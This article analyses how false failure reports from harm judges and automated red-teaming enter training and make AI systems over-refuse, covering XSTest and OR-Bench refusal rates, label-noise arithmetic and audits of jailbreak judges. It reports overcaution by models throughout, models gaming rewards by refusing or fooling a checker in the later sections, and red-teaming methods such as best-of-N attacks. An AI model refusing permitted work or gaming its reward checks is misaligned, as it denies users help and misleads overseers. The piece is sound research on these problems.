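# How training on false-positive failures makes AI systems overcautious

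## False alarms and how they enter training

An AI system is overcautious when it avoids useful behaviour that is safe. In language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, this is mostly over-refusal, which means declining requests the model should have answered. In a robot or a game-playing agent it looks more like timidity, as when a delivery robot stays out of a corridor where nothing has ever gone wrong. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites an early complaint, a 2023 thread on the forum Hacker News headed "Claude 2.1 Refuses to kill a Python process". Programmers ordinarily say "kill a process" to mean stopping a running program.

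Developers make systems safer partly by training them on records of their own failures, and software generates many of those records. Some come from an abstract model, a simplified description of a system that allows everything the system can do and usually some things it cannot. Others come from automated red-teaming, in which software, often another language model, searches for inputs that make the system behave badly. The rest come from harm classifiers, which are models that label a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless. A classifier that decides whether a red-teaming attempt succeeded is called a judge.

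A false alarm is a report that a system failed when it did nothing harmful, or when the reported failure could not occur. If false alarms go into training alongside real failures, the system may learn to avoid things that were never dangerous. This is plausible but hard to show, because a system can also become overcautious for reasons that involve no mistaken report.

### One prompt through the loop

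The request "how do I kill a Python process?" is a look-alike prompt, a harmless request that resembles a harmful one in wording or topic. The steps below are a simplified outline, since developers differ in how many they automate and where a person checks the result.

A red-teaming model, told to write requests that might draw out violent content, produces a few hundred, including one that asks how to kill a process. The model under test correctly answers that the user should look up the process number and then send the stop command. A judge labels the answer harmful because the word "kill" is followed by step-by-step instructions. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on safety judges, lists this kind of keyword-triggering as a main source of disagreement over prompts that are safe but sensitive. Cui and colleagues also found that their automatic moderators flagged prompts as toxic because of certain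 words, even when the prompts drew safe answers, so they had a model without safety training answer the prompts and then judged the answers.

Next, the software stores the request and replaces the good answer with a refusal as the training target. Training then makes the model more likely to refuse that request. Because the model uses the same parameters to answer every request, this can also make it more likely to refuse similar requests, such as how to kill a frozen app or perhaps how to kill weeds.

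In the next round, the red-teamer tries something similar. The model refuses, the judge finds nothing harmful, and the software logs a success. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal is itself safe content. A harm classifier will therefore label it safe even when the request was harmless. This loop can't detect unnecessary refusals, so someone has to test for them separately with harmless prompts.

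### What a wrong report gets wrong

In the Python case, the behaviour happened but the label was wrong. A person or a better judge who checked the answer again would correct the label.

A failure report from an abstract model can also be wrong because the reported behaviour is impossible. Suppose engineers describe a level crossing loosely enough that the gate can rise while the track sensor still detects a train. A search of that description will find a collision. If the real gate has an interlock that prevents this sequence, the collision is a spurious counterexample, a failure in the abstract model that the real system cannot produce. Rereading the report for harm would not expose the error, because a collision is harmful. Someone has to replay the sequence on the real system or on a more exact description of it.

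Other failures are real and harmful, but no policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) could have avoided them. If a driving simulator places a pedestrian one metre in front of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, it will record a crash whatever the controller does. The term "false alarm" fits this case only loosely, because the record is accurate and the error is in blaming the controller. A controller penalised for such crashes in training has no better manoeuvre to learn. It can reduce its penalties only by driving less or by avoiding streets where pedestrians might appear.

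### How a report becomes behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way for false alarms to enter training. Developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a target answer y, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce −log p(y | x), which is larger when the model assigns the target a lower probability. This trains the model to reproduce the target whether or not it is correct, so a refusal included because of a judge's error affects the parameters in the same way as a refusal of a request for a bomb recipe.

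In reward-based training, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers, and a harm classifier can contribute part of the score. A false alarm lowers the score of a good answer, and a classifier with a consistent fault will do this every time a similar answer turns up. The model may learn to avoid the penalty by refusing, but a vague answer or a lecture might work equally well. Constrained reinforcement learning, a variant that matters for robots and simulated agents, measures danger separately as a "cost". The agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost under a limit. False alarms count towards that limit, which leaves the agent less room for useful behaviour.

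In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the current system fail, train on those inputs, and search again. The method determines which inputs the system trains on, and the update after each search may be supervised or reward-based. In the textbook form, developers choose parameters that minimise the worst loss the search can find near each example, averaged over the examples. A search for flagged answers will collect both real failures by the model and answers the judge flagged by mistake, and as the model improves, fewer real failures remain to be found.

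How mistaken labels shift the boundary between answering and refusing is a statistical question, and how often judges actually err is one for audits.

### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), a figure of speech, or a violent verb with a harmless object or a setting such as a video game. Others ask for definitions, historical facts or private details of fictional characters. The dataset also includes 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Every prompt is a single English sentence.

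Two annotators read each answer and labelled it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. They agreed on at least 93.8% of the prompts for every model. An answer that only proposes an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, counts as a full refusal. An answer that scolds the user for wanting to kill time at an airport and then suggests ways to pass it counts as a partial refusal. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6% when it ran with its original system prompt (the instructions a developer places before every conversation).

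A set of 250 prompts is small, and it soon became too easy for newer models. Cui and colleagues built a larger one, OR-Bench, by automating the writing. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each request as five prompts meant to sound harmful but be harmless. Three other language models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed. The researchers then selected a hard subset of around 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and added 600 toxic prompts as a check. They counted refusals by matching keywords for the full set and by using GPT-4 for the hard and toxic sets. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which uses OR-Bench's classifier, describes its three labels: direct answer, direct refusal and indirect refusal. Both kinds of refusal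 count towards the over-refusal rate.

Refusal rates on the hard subset are high because it consists of prompts that several models refuse. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of it, compared with 73% of the full set. The safety labels come from models, and in the paper's calibration these voting models passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. If a tenth of the rewritten prompts were toxic, about 1.8% of the final set would be harmful. That is a good result for an inexpensive pipeline, but it would amount to some 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts. Selecting prompts that several models refuse would tend to gather the harmful ones in the hard subset unless a later check removed them, so some of the "over-refusals" there may be correct.

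What counts as a refusal depends heavily on the detection method. Röttger and colleagues found that string matching scored GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because GPT-4 began by saying sorry. String matching can also miss many refusals. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a check of opening phrases found refusals on 53.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts for one configuration of the language model LLaDA, while a trained classifier found them on 97.5%. Even with a perfect detector, researchers must decide how to count partial answers. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) count a cautious but constructive partial answer as a success on both harmless and toxic prompts. On their test, DeepSeek-R1 complies with 87.53% of the harmless prompts under the usual choice between compliance and refusal, and gives a useful answer to 99.66% under their scoring.

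These rates mean little without the refusal rate on harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything scores perfectly on harmless ones. The first version of Mistral's small 2023 model came close to this, fully refusing 0.8% of the safe XSTest prompts and only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo went from refusing 57.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts to 12.7% over successive versions, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. Most developers seem to have traded one kind of error for the other more than they reduced both.

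### Where models stand in 2026

XSTest no longer separates the leading models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces scores from HELM, a public Stanford leaderboard where six well-known models of 2025 all scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest. GPT-5 and Grok-4 tied at 0.97 on XSTest but scored 0.98 and 0.40 respectively on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks the test as saturated. Some of this progress may come from practice on the test, since Röttger reports in *Tackling Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used it to evaluate and improve their models.

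In August 2026, Jordan sent thousands of prompts from public test sets to six current models and found the older over-refusal sets close to saturated (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The hard part of OR-Bench still drew refusals. Of these prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused 6.2%.

A filter is a separate classifier that reads a request or an answer at deployment and blocks it. Users cannot always tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal, but only the second figure can reflect overcaution that the model has learned. A study that combines the two figures would attribute nearly four times as many refusals to the model's training as it should. Developers can make filters strict on purpose. Anthropic says the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model with strong hacking skills,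 have a wider safety margin, so they block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". But a filter is also a trained model, and false alarms in its own training data could make it too quick to block.

The trade-off is starker in smaller models that anyone can download. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates on 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful OR-Bench requests, first as plain text and then with a blank image attached.

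| Model | Harmless, text only | Harmless, blank image | Harmful, text only | Harmful, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 15.6% | 76.9% | 92.5% |

The picture carries no information about the request, and no retraining took place between the columns. Refusals rose on both sides anyway.

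Models still over-refuse often on harder or narrower tests. Zhang and colleagues tested the same group of models on several prompt sets and found average refusal rates of 12.1% on XSTest, 6.2% on OR-Bench and 40.46% on their own set, which included only prompts that at least one model had refused. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of runs on benign prompts, though there were only twelve such prompts and developers may well prefer to refuse too often in biology. Newer models do not always refuse less. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in tests of hacking requests to its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

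### The causal question

The effect of false reports is the difference in overcaution between two versions of the same system, one trained on the reports as they arrived and the other with only the false ones removed or corrected. High refusal rates on XSTest or OR-Bench do not establish this effect, because at least three other explanations also predict them.

One possible explanation for overcaution is that every label was right but the data were one-sided. Röttger and colleagues suspect that when Meta trained Llama 2 for safety, words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts. A model that saw only dangerous uses of "killing" would not learn from them that killing a Python process is harmless. Röttger's team could not check this because Meta had not published the data. Zhang and colleagues offer indirect support, because they found that fine-tuning on helpful answers to harmless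 prompts that look harmful substantially reduced unnecessary refusals. But the same training would probably also help a model that false alarms had made overcautious, so the result does not show which cause was responsible.

Another explanation is that models rely on shallow cues. A model may have plenty of information about what a request means and still decide by its vocabulary, which Röttger and colleagues call lexical overfitting. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) marked the words likely to trigger a refusal in each of its 580 test prompts. It found that models complied with safe requests more often when they were told to ignore such words or when the requests were rephrased. *SSP-Bench* (2026) attributes the link between the two kinds of refusal to surface features that harmful and benign test items share. This explanation only partly competes with the previous one,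 because a model that decides by vocabulary would also generalize from false alarms. One wrong refusal about killing a process would make it more likely to refuse any request containing "kill".

Some over-refusal may also be deliberate policy. Röttger and colleagues allow that it may be an acceptable trade-off, and suggest that OpenAI might want GPT-4 to be very sensitive about privacy even if it then withholds facts about fictional people. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of their questions of that type. If a developer chose that trade-off, the refusals result from a decision about risk, and cleaning the reports would not remove them. A developer can also make this choice outside training, through the system prompt. Removing Llama 2's system prompt reduced its full refusals of safe prompts from 38% to 14%, and giving Mistral's model a safety prompt raised them from 0.8% to 9.6%.

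An experiment can separate these causes by changing only whether the labels are true and keeping the starting model, prompts and deployment settings fixed. Comparing the refusal rates of two commercial models cannot separate them, because the models differ in all of these respects.

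## What statistics predicts when safe behaviour is labelled as failure

We can use simple probability to predict part of what such an experiment should find, including when false alarms make a learner overcautious and when they change almost nothing. The rates in the worked examples are illustrative.

### Rare failures, mostly false reports

Suppose a model answers 10,000 requests and 1% of its answers are harmful. A judge catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. That makes 95 real reports and 495 false alarms, so only about 16% of the reports are real. This share is the precision. If p is the true failure rate, r the detection rate (the share of real failures that the judge catches) and f the false-positive rate (the share of safe cases that it flags), then

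precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Catching every harmful answer would raise precision only to 17%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate f to 0.5% would raise it to 66%. Precision also depends heavily on how often the model fails. If a weak model fails on 20% of red-teaming prompts, 83% of the original judge's reports are correct. Once training has reduced the failure rate to 0.1%, fewer than 2% of its reports are correct. A developer who keeps the same judge through many rounds of adversarial training therefore gets worse data as the model gets safer.

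The same arithmetic applies to mathematics training in which a model learns from those of its solutions that a checker accepts as correct. As before, an imperfect detector is used to find something rare. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives that the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises as the model's success rate falls.

The damage from low precision depends on what else goes into training. If the developer trains on all 10,000 answers, 5% of the harmless ones are mislabelled, but 84% of the examples are mislabelled if the developer trains only on the reports.

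### Searching until the judge objects

Red-teaming software makes many attempts. If each attempt on a perfectly safe system has a chance f of drawing a false alarm, and the errors are independent, then N attempts produce at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N.

Suppose a judge labels 99% of safe answers correctly and its errors are independent. Even if a model answers safely every time, the chance that the judge flags at least one answer as a failure is about 63% over 100 attempts and more than 99% over 500. A report from this judge that "the attack succeeded within 500 tries" is therefore almost uninformative.

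The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. A judge triggered by one phrase will flag every attempt containing it and pass the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect checkers in reinforcement learning, reports a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures across eight attempts at the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. When errors are correlated, the chance of at least one false alarm is lower than the formula predicts, but the false alarms that do occur cluster on the same subject.

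Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote can make errors worse when the judge tends to misread the same answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which a checker accepts some wrong answers, six in ten of them, on 75% of calls and the others on 5%. A single call accepts 47% of the wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%, because it accepts every answer that the checker accepts more often than not. If 40% of all answers are right and the checker accepts nine in ten of those either way, precision falls from 56% to 50%. In red-teaming, a majority vote would likewise label a harmless answer as a failure if the judge misreads it three times out of four.

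Retrying until a check passes causes a further problem. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of unit tests, some of which let buggy programs through. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

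Suppose red-teaming software tries each prompt repeatedly and stops at the first flag. The model fails 50% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half, and the judge has r = 95% and f = 1%. On the first attempt, 3% of flags are false alarms. By the tenth, 87% of new flags are false alarms, even though the judge is unchanged, because the software has already stopped on nearly all the vulnerable prompts.

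Some attack software keeps whichever candidates the judge scores as most harmful. Each score is the true harmfulness of the system's answer plus the judge's error. If the system is safe, its answers are all equally harmless, so the highest score is the one with the largest error. If some answers are harmful, the software selects for both harm and error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, lists this effect as regressional Goodhart, better known as the optimizer's curse.

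*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) quantifies the error in a related problem, picking the highest-scoring of K changes to a system. The winner's measured advantage overstates its true advantage by (1 − s)σκ, where σ is the spread of the measured scores, s is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 2.5 when K is 100. If s is one half, the best of 100 candidates looks about 2.5σ better than average but is only about 1.25σ better.

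Errors can also overtake the signal altogether. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied the choice of the highest-scoring of n answers when right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. With bell-shaped scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)].

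If harmful answers average 1.5 points more than harmless ones on a judge's scale, and the spread is 1 for harmful answers and 1.5 for harmless ones, then n* is about 90. A search through thousands of candidates would then mostly return harmless answers that the judge had scored much too high. The formula is an approximation for large samples and ignores how common each kind of answer is.

Selecting for high scores does not always favour errors over true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated picking the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates, where each score was the candidate's true value plus an independent error. When the errors followed a normal distribution, the true value of the selected candidate kept rising with the number of candidates. When extreme errors were common enough, it never rose much above zero. A judge whose errors are small and rarely extreme would therefore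 still lead a search towards real failures, but a judge that is badly wrong about a few kinds of case might not.

### Moving the line between answering and refusing

Some requests are harmful only some of the time. "How do I get into a locked car?" comes mostly from owners and occasionally from thieves. Let h be the true probability that a request of a given kind is harmful, and suppose that a learner refuses when this probability, as it appears in the training labels, reaches t. If a share q of safe examples carries the label "harmful" and no harmful example is missed, the labels show harm with probability h + q(1 − h). Setting this equal to t and solving for h gives the true probability at which the learner starts to refuse:

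h = (t − q) / (1 − q).

With t = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the learner refuses requests when h is 0.375 or higher. It therefore wrongly refuses requests with a true risk between 37.5% and 50%.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives the general rule for a threshold of one half under class-conditional noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the example is truly safe or harmful. If a share q of safe examples is labelled "harmful" and a share m of harmful examples is labelled "safe", a threshold of one half on the noisy labels corresponds to a true probability of harm of (½ − q) / (1 − q − m).

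| Safe examples labelled harmful | Harmful examples labelled safe | True risk at which the learner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 42.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 0% | 20% | 62.5% |

Missed failures move the line in the opposite direction, and if the two error rates are equal, the line stays where it was. A developer who removed only the false alarms from the fourth row would move the learner to the fifth row and make it too permissive.

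Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that labelling errors equally common in both directions are harmless only at a decision threshold of one half. Safety training seldom uses that threshold, since most people would want a model to refuse requests that are much less than 50% likely to be dangerous. If a developer wants the model to refuse any request with at least a 10% chance of being harmful, and 10% of labels are wrong in each direction, even a perfectly safe kind of request will be labelled harmful 10% of the time, so the model will learn to refuse everything.

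Selecting training data also shifts the line. If a developer keeps every report but only a tenth of the answers that the judge passed, then with a perfect judge and t = 0.5, the learner would refuse from a true risk of 9.1%, because the discarded examples were all safe. If the judge also flags 5% of safe answers, the learner would refuse from 4.3%. Most of the shift from 50% to 4.3% comes from one-sided data with correct labels, which is the rival explanation that Röttger and colleagues proposed for Llama 2.

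Without such selection, evenly spread labelling errors have little effect on clear cases. If h is close to zero for killing a Python process, a learner with a threshold of one half will keep answering until nearly half of all safe examples carry the wrong label. On this theory, an average error rate of a few percent cannot explain refusals of plainly harmless requests. One possible explanation is that the errors cluster.

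### When the errors cluster

Menon and colleagues' more general formula lets the error rates differ from one example to the next. Suppose that 2% of safe requests are about stopping computer programs, and that a judge wrongly flags 60% of these because of words like "kill" but only 0.5% of other safe requests. Its average false-positive rate is about 1.7%, which looks excellent. But most safe requests about stopping programs are labelled "harmful", so a learner that refuses whenever it estimates the chance of a "harmful" label at more than one half will refuse the whole topic. If the judge made three times as many errors but spread them evenly across safe requests, the learner would not refuse any clearly safe request.

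If a topic carries some real risk, a lower false-positive rate can have the same effect. When the true risk is 20%, labelling 40% of safe behaviour as failure raises the apparent risk to 52%.

Experiments on image labels and simulated data support much of this. Large networks can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks trained to read handwritten digits with twenty noisy labels for every clean one still learned well, as long as the correct label was at least slightly more likely than any other. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proved a version of this result for evenly spread errors and left errors that depend on the class or the example for later work.

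This reassurance is weaker for refusals. With ten digits, the errors can be spread over nine wrong labels, so the right label can be the most common with little more than a tenth of the total, but with only "answer" and "refuse" it needs more than half. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculated that an ideal classifier with ten classes withstands evenly spread errors until 90% of labels are wrong, but that the limit can be as low as 50% when each class is mislabelled as only one other class. They then trained small networks on simulated points and put the errors on the clearest examples, far from any boundary between classes, where they would do the most damage. Accuracy dropped significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. A judge that fails an answer about killing a Python process because of the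 word "kill" makes this kind of error, since the request is clearly harmless.

Preference data, in which a label marks one of two answers as better, show a similar weakness. A false alarm in such data would be a label that marks a refusal as better than a good answer. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reversed preference labels with a probability that depended on the example. As the share of reversed labels grew, the performance of two standard training methods, DPO and SimPO, fell quickly, while methods designed for noisy labels held up better. The reversals were not specifically about safety, so the result supports the general worry about errors that depend on the example but doesn't show whether a model would become more or less cautious.

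Averages can hide clustering. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models to program, using real test suites that accepted some faulty code. The errors did not grow during training, and performance on held-out problems stayed within the margin the researchers had set in advance. Yet nearly half of the reward given in error went to real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could have been identified beforehand. Forcing equal rates across topics is not a simple fix. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) showed in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that such a constraint can make a classifier less accurate and less fair if it ignores differences in the groups' error rates.

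### When a flag costs more than an answer earns

In reward-based training, the size of the penalty matters as well as the error rate. If a helpful answer scores b, a flag subtracts L and a refusal scores 0, then answering a safe request scores b − fL on average, where f is the false-positive rate. Answering is better than refusing only while fL is below b. With b = 1 and L = 10, the break-even false-positive rate is 10%. If the judge flags 15% of good answers on some topic, answering loses half a point on average. A model that maximises reward will then refuse the topic, whereas one that followed the majority of labels would keep answering, because 85% of the answers were not flagged.

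*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same reasoning to factual questions. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. A flagged answer in the example above also ends up with a score of minus nine.

For requests with some real risk, false positives make the model more cautious well before their rate f reaches the break-even level. If an answer gets a reward of b whether or not it is harmful, the expected reward is b − L[hr + (1 − h)f]. With r = 95% and no false positives, this is positive up to a true risk h of 10.5%. With f = 5%, half the break-even level, it is positive only up to 5.6%, so the model will accept about half as much risk.

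*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It models reinforcement learning with a checker that makes random mistakes. The outcome depends on J, the chance that the checker rewards a good answer minus the chance that it rewards a bad one. When J is positive, the model still learns to give good answers, and errors mainly slow it down. When J is negative, it learns to give bad ones. The paper's experiments on Python programming, with errors added artificially, reproduced this switch at J = 0. By this account, a judge that wrongly rejects 20% of good answers and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones has a J of 0.7, well above zero.

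The contradiction goes away once refusal is one of the options. Suppose that, for a safe request, an answer counts as good and a refusal as bad, and the reward goes to anything the judge considers harmless. Answers earn the reward with probability 1 − f, while refusals always earn it because they contain nothing harmful. J is therefore (1 − f) − 1 = −f, so training makes refusals more common however small f is. A separate reward for helpfulness can reverse this only if it is large enough to outweigh the false alarms, which is the break-even condition again.

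*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the reward argument. It trained models with different rewards to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. Another also compared the output with a reference answer. A much larger model then judged how often the trained models exploited the reward, chiefly by refusing too much.

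| Reward and inputs | 2-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Favours refusal, clear inputs | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Checks the answer, clear inputs | 25.5% | 11.9% |

On ambiguous inputs, the small model's rate of exploiting the refusal-favouring reward rose to 48.1%, and it refused more often. This fits the prediction that a shifted line matters most for requests near it. The larger model exploited the same reward less than half as often, which a formula containing only b, L and f would not predict. The experiment confirms that models respond to lopsided incentives, but it doesn't show that false alarms create those incentives, because nobody mislabelled individual answers.

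The break-even point also depends on how good the model's answers are. In a small example from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compared four responses to a harmless request. An answer based on the available files scored 2.5, a refusal scored 2.0, and two answers that ignored the files scored lower. A model that could not yet produce the best answer would have learned from this comparison to refuse.

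### What the formulas leave out

The reward calculation covers only two choices, but a language model has many. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that fooled the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. If a model can find a phrasing that the judge accepts, false alarms might produce odd wording instead of refusals. But giving up earned no more than a rejected answer in this experiment, whereas in safety training a refusal usually earns more than a flagged answer. Egashira and colleagues also note that when a checker rejects everything in a domain, the model gets no useful signal, so its performance there can at best stay the same.

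The calculations also assume that a model knows the relevant probabilities and acts on them exactly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that its scoring rule rewards a model for declining when it is unsure of being right, but does not give the model that probability. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told Google's Gemma 27B how confident it had to be before answering. The model followed this threshold only roughly, with one extra point of confidence offsetting about two thirds of a point of threshold. If a model applies its threshold this loosely, refusals would probably increase gradually as the false-positive rate rises, rather than switch suddenly at 10%.

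Training details can matter more than the error rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate. Gupta and Joshi's review also found that judges' error rates can shift as the model changes, so an f measured before training may be out of date by the end. Judges may also fail in new ways on new material, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines for red-teaming.

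Perhaps the largest gap in the formulas is that they leave out generalisation. They treat each kind of request separately, but in a real network training on one kind affects others. Correct labels on requests about killing weeds might keep the model from becoming overcautious about killing processes, or false alarms about processes might make it overcautious about weeds. We can't work out from p, r and f which effect is stronger in a given model.

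## Audits of how often automated failure reports are wrong

The formulas in the last section need a real false-positive rate. Researchers estimate one by having people label answers that an automated judge has also labelled and counting the disagreements. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the criterion for a successful attack, such as a company's policy on harmful content, from the judge used to approximate it. People's labels also approximate that criterion, though usually more closely. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, observe that researchers rarely evaluate safety judges beyond their agreement with people on simple, static benchmarks.

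### Checking a judge's flags by hand

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on the kind of answers that red-teaming software collects. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in the HarmBench test set and put them to four open models, ranging in size from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B. They used five attack methods, the simplest being to send the request unaltered. A first judge, a fine-tuned version of a grader called StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and only answers scoring above 0.5 were passed to people for labelling. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these themselves, and workers hired through the company Labelbox labelled another 4,272.

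The labellers used a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance. The researchers counted level 3 (partial compliance with caveats) and above as harmful. Labellers looked at whether the model had tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. This broad definition of harm should make false alarms rarer.

Four other judges then labelled 2,746 of the answers. Half of the answers selected from each combination of model and attack were harmful, so random guessing would score 50%. The HarmBench classifier, a language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful answers, scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

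Choosing a different threshold would not have helped much. On Llama's answers, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

It is harder to say how many of the first judge's flags were false alarms, because the paper's figures conflict. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, but gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what those counts imply. It also gives the total as both 6,442 and 6,642, and only the second matches the counts. The share of flags that were false alarms is 78% if the counts are right and 22% if the percentages are right. The paper also says that the number of answers falls as the scale rises from 1 to 5. The two harmless levels must then hold at least two fifths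 of the answers, which favours the counts and rules out 22%. But the paper calls the split "relatively balanced", so it would be unwise to quote either share without a recount of the released labels.

Even an exact share would apply only to this sample of flagged answers. The researchers made sure that every combination of attack and model supplied at least 105 answers, and some requests supplied far more answers than others. One attack method, best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. A developer with a different mix of models, requests and attempts would get a different share.

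### More attempts and more judges

Best-of-N attacks keep searching until the judge flags an attempt. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any attempt, and by that rule best-of-N looked like the strongest attack in one of the paper's comparisons. It came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were real.

They recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before concluding that a model is vulnerable. If 30% of flags are real and the errors are independent, one flag means a 30% chance that the model did something harmful, while five flags mean an 83% chance that at least one is real. Collecting more flags therefore measures the model better, but it doesn't improve the training data. A developer who trained on all five flagged answers would still be training on three or four false alarms, on average.

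Refining the attacks also seems to have uncovered little additional harm. People's ratings of the flagged answers stayed roughly level, and so did the judges' accuracy. The judges' scores did not rise consistently either, so this is weaker evidence for the optimizer's curse than it first appears. All the answers had already passed the first judge, which would hide much of any improvement between early and late attempts.

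Adding judges did not solve the problem. On several of the paper's 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. When three of the four judges misjudged an answer, the fourth judge's accuracy fell to as little as 17%, compared with a little over 50% overall. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. A developer who kept only the reports on which every judge agreed could therefore keep many of the false alarms.

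Average accuracy rose to 70% on the 41 requests that the judges handled best. But the researchers picked those requests using the same labels, so the judges would probably do somewhat worse on new answers to them.

### The same classifier at 90% accuracy

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) also tested the HarmBench classifier, and it did far better. The test used 596 completions (answers paired with the requests that produced them) from HarmBench's own validation set. Three people labelled each completion, and the majority label was taken as correct. The classifier agreed with that label 90.1% of the time. Gao also had three general-purpose language models judge the same completions using a short set of instructions. In the table, recall is the detection rate from the last section, and the false-positive rates are calculated from Gao's other figures.

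| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | about 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | about 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | about 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | under 1% |

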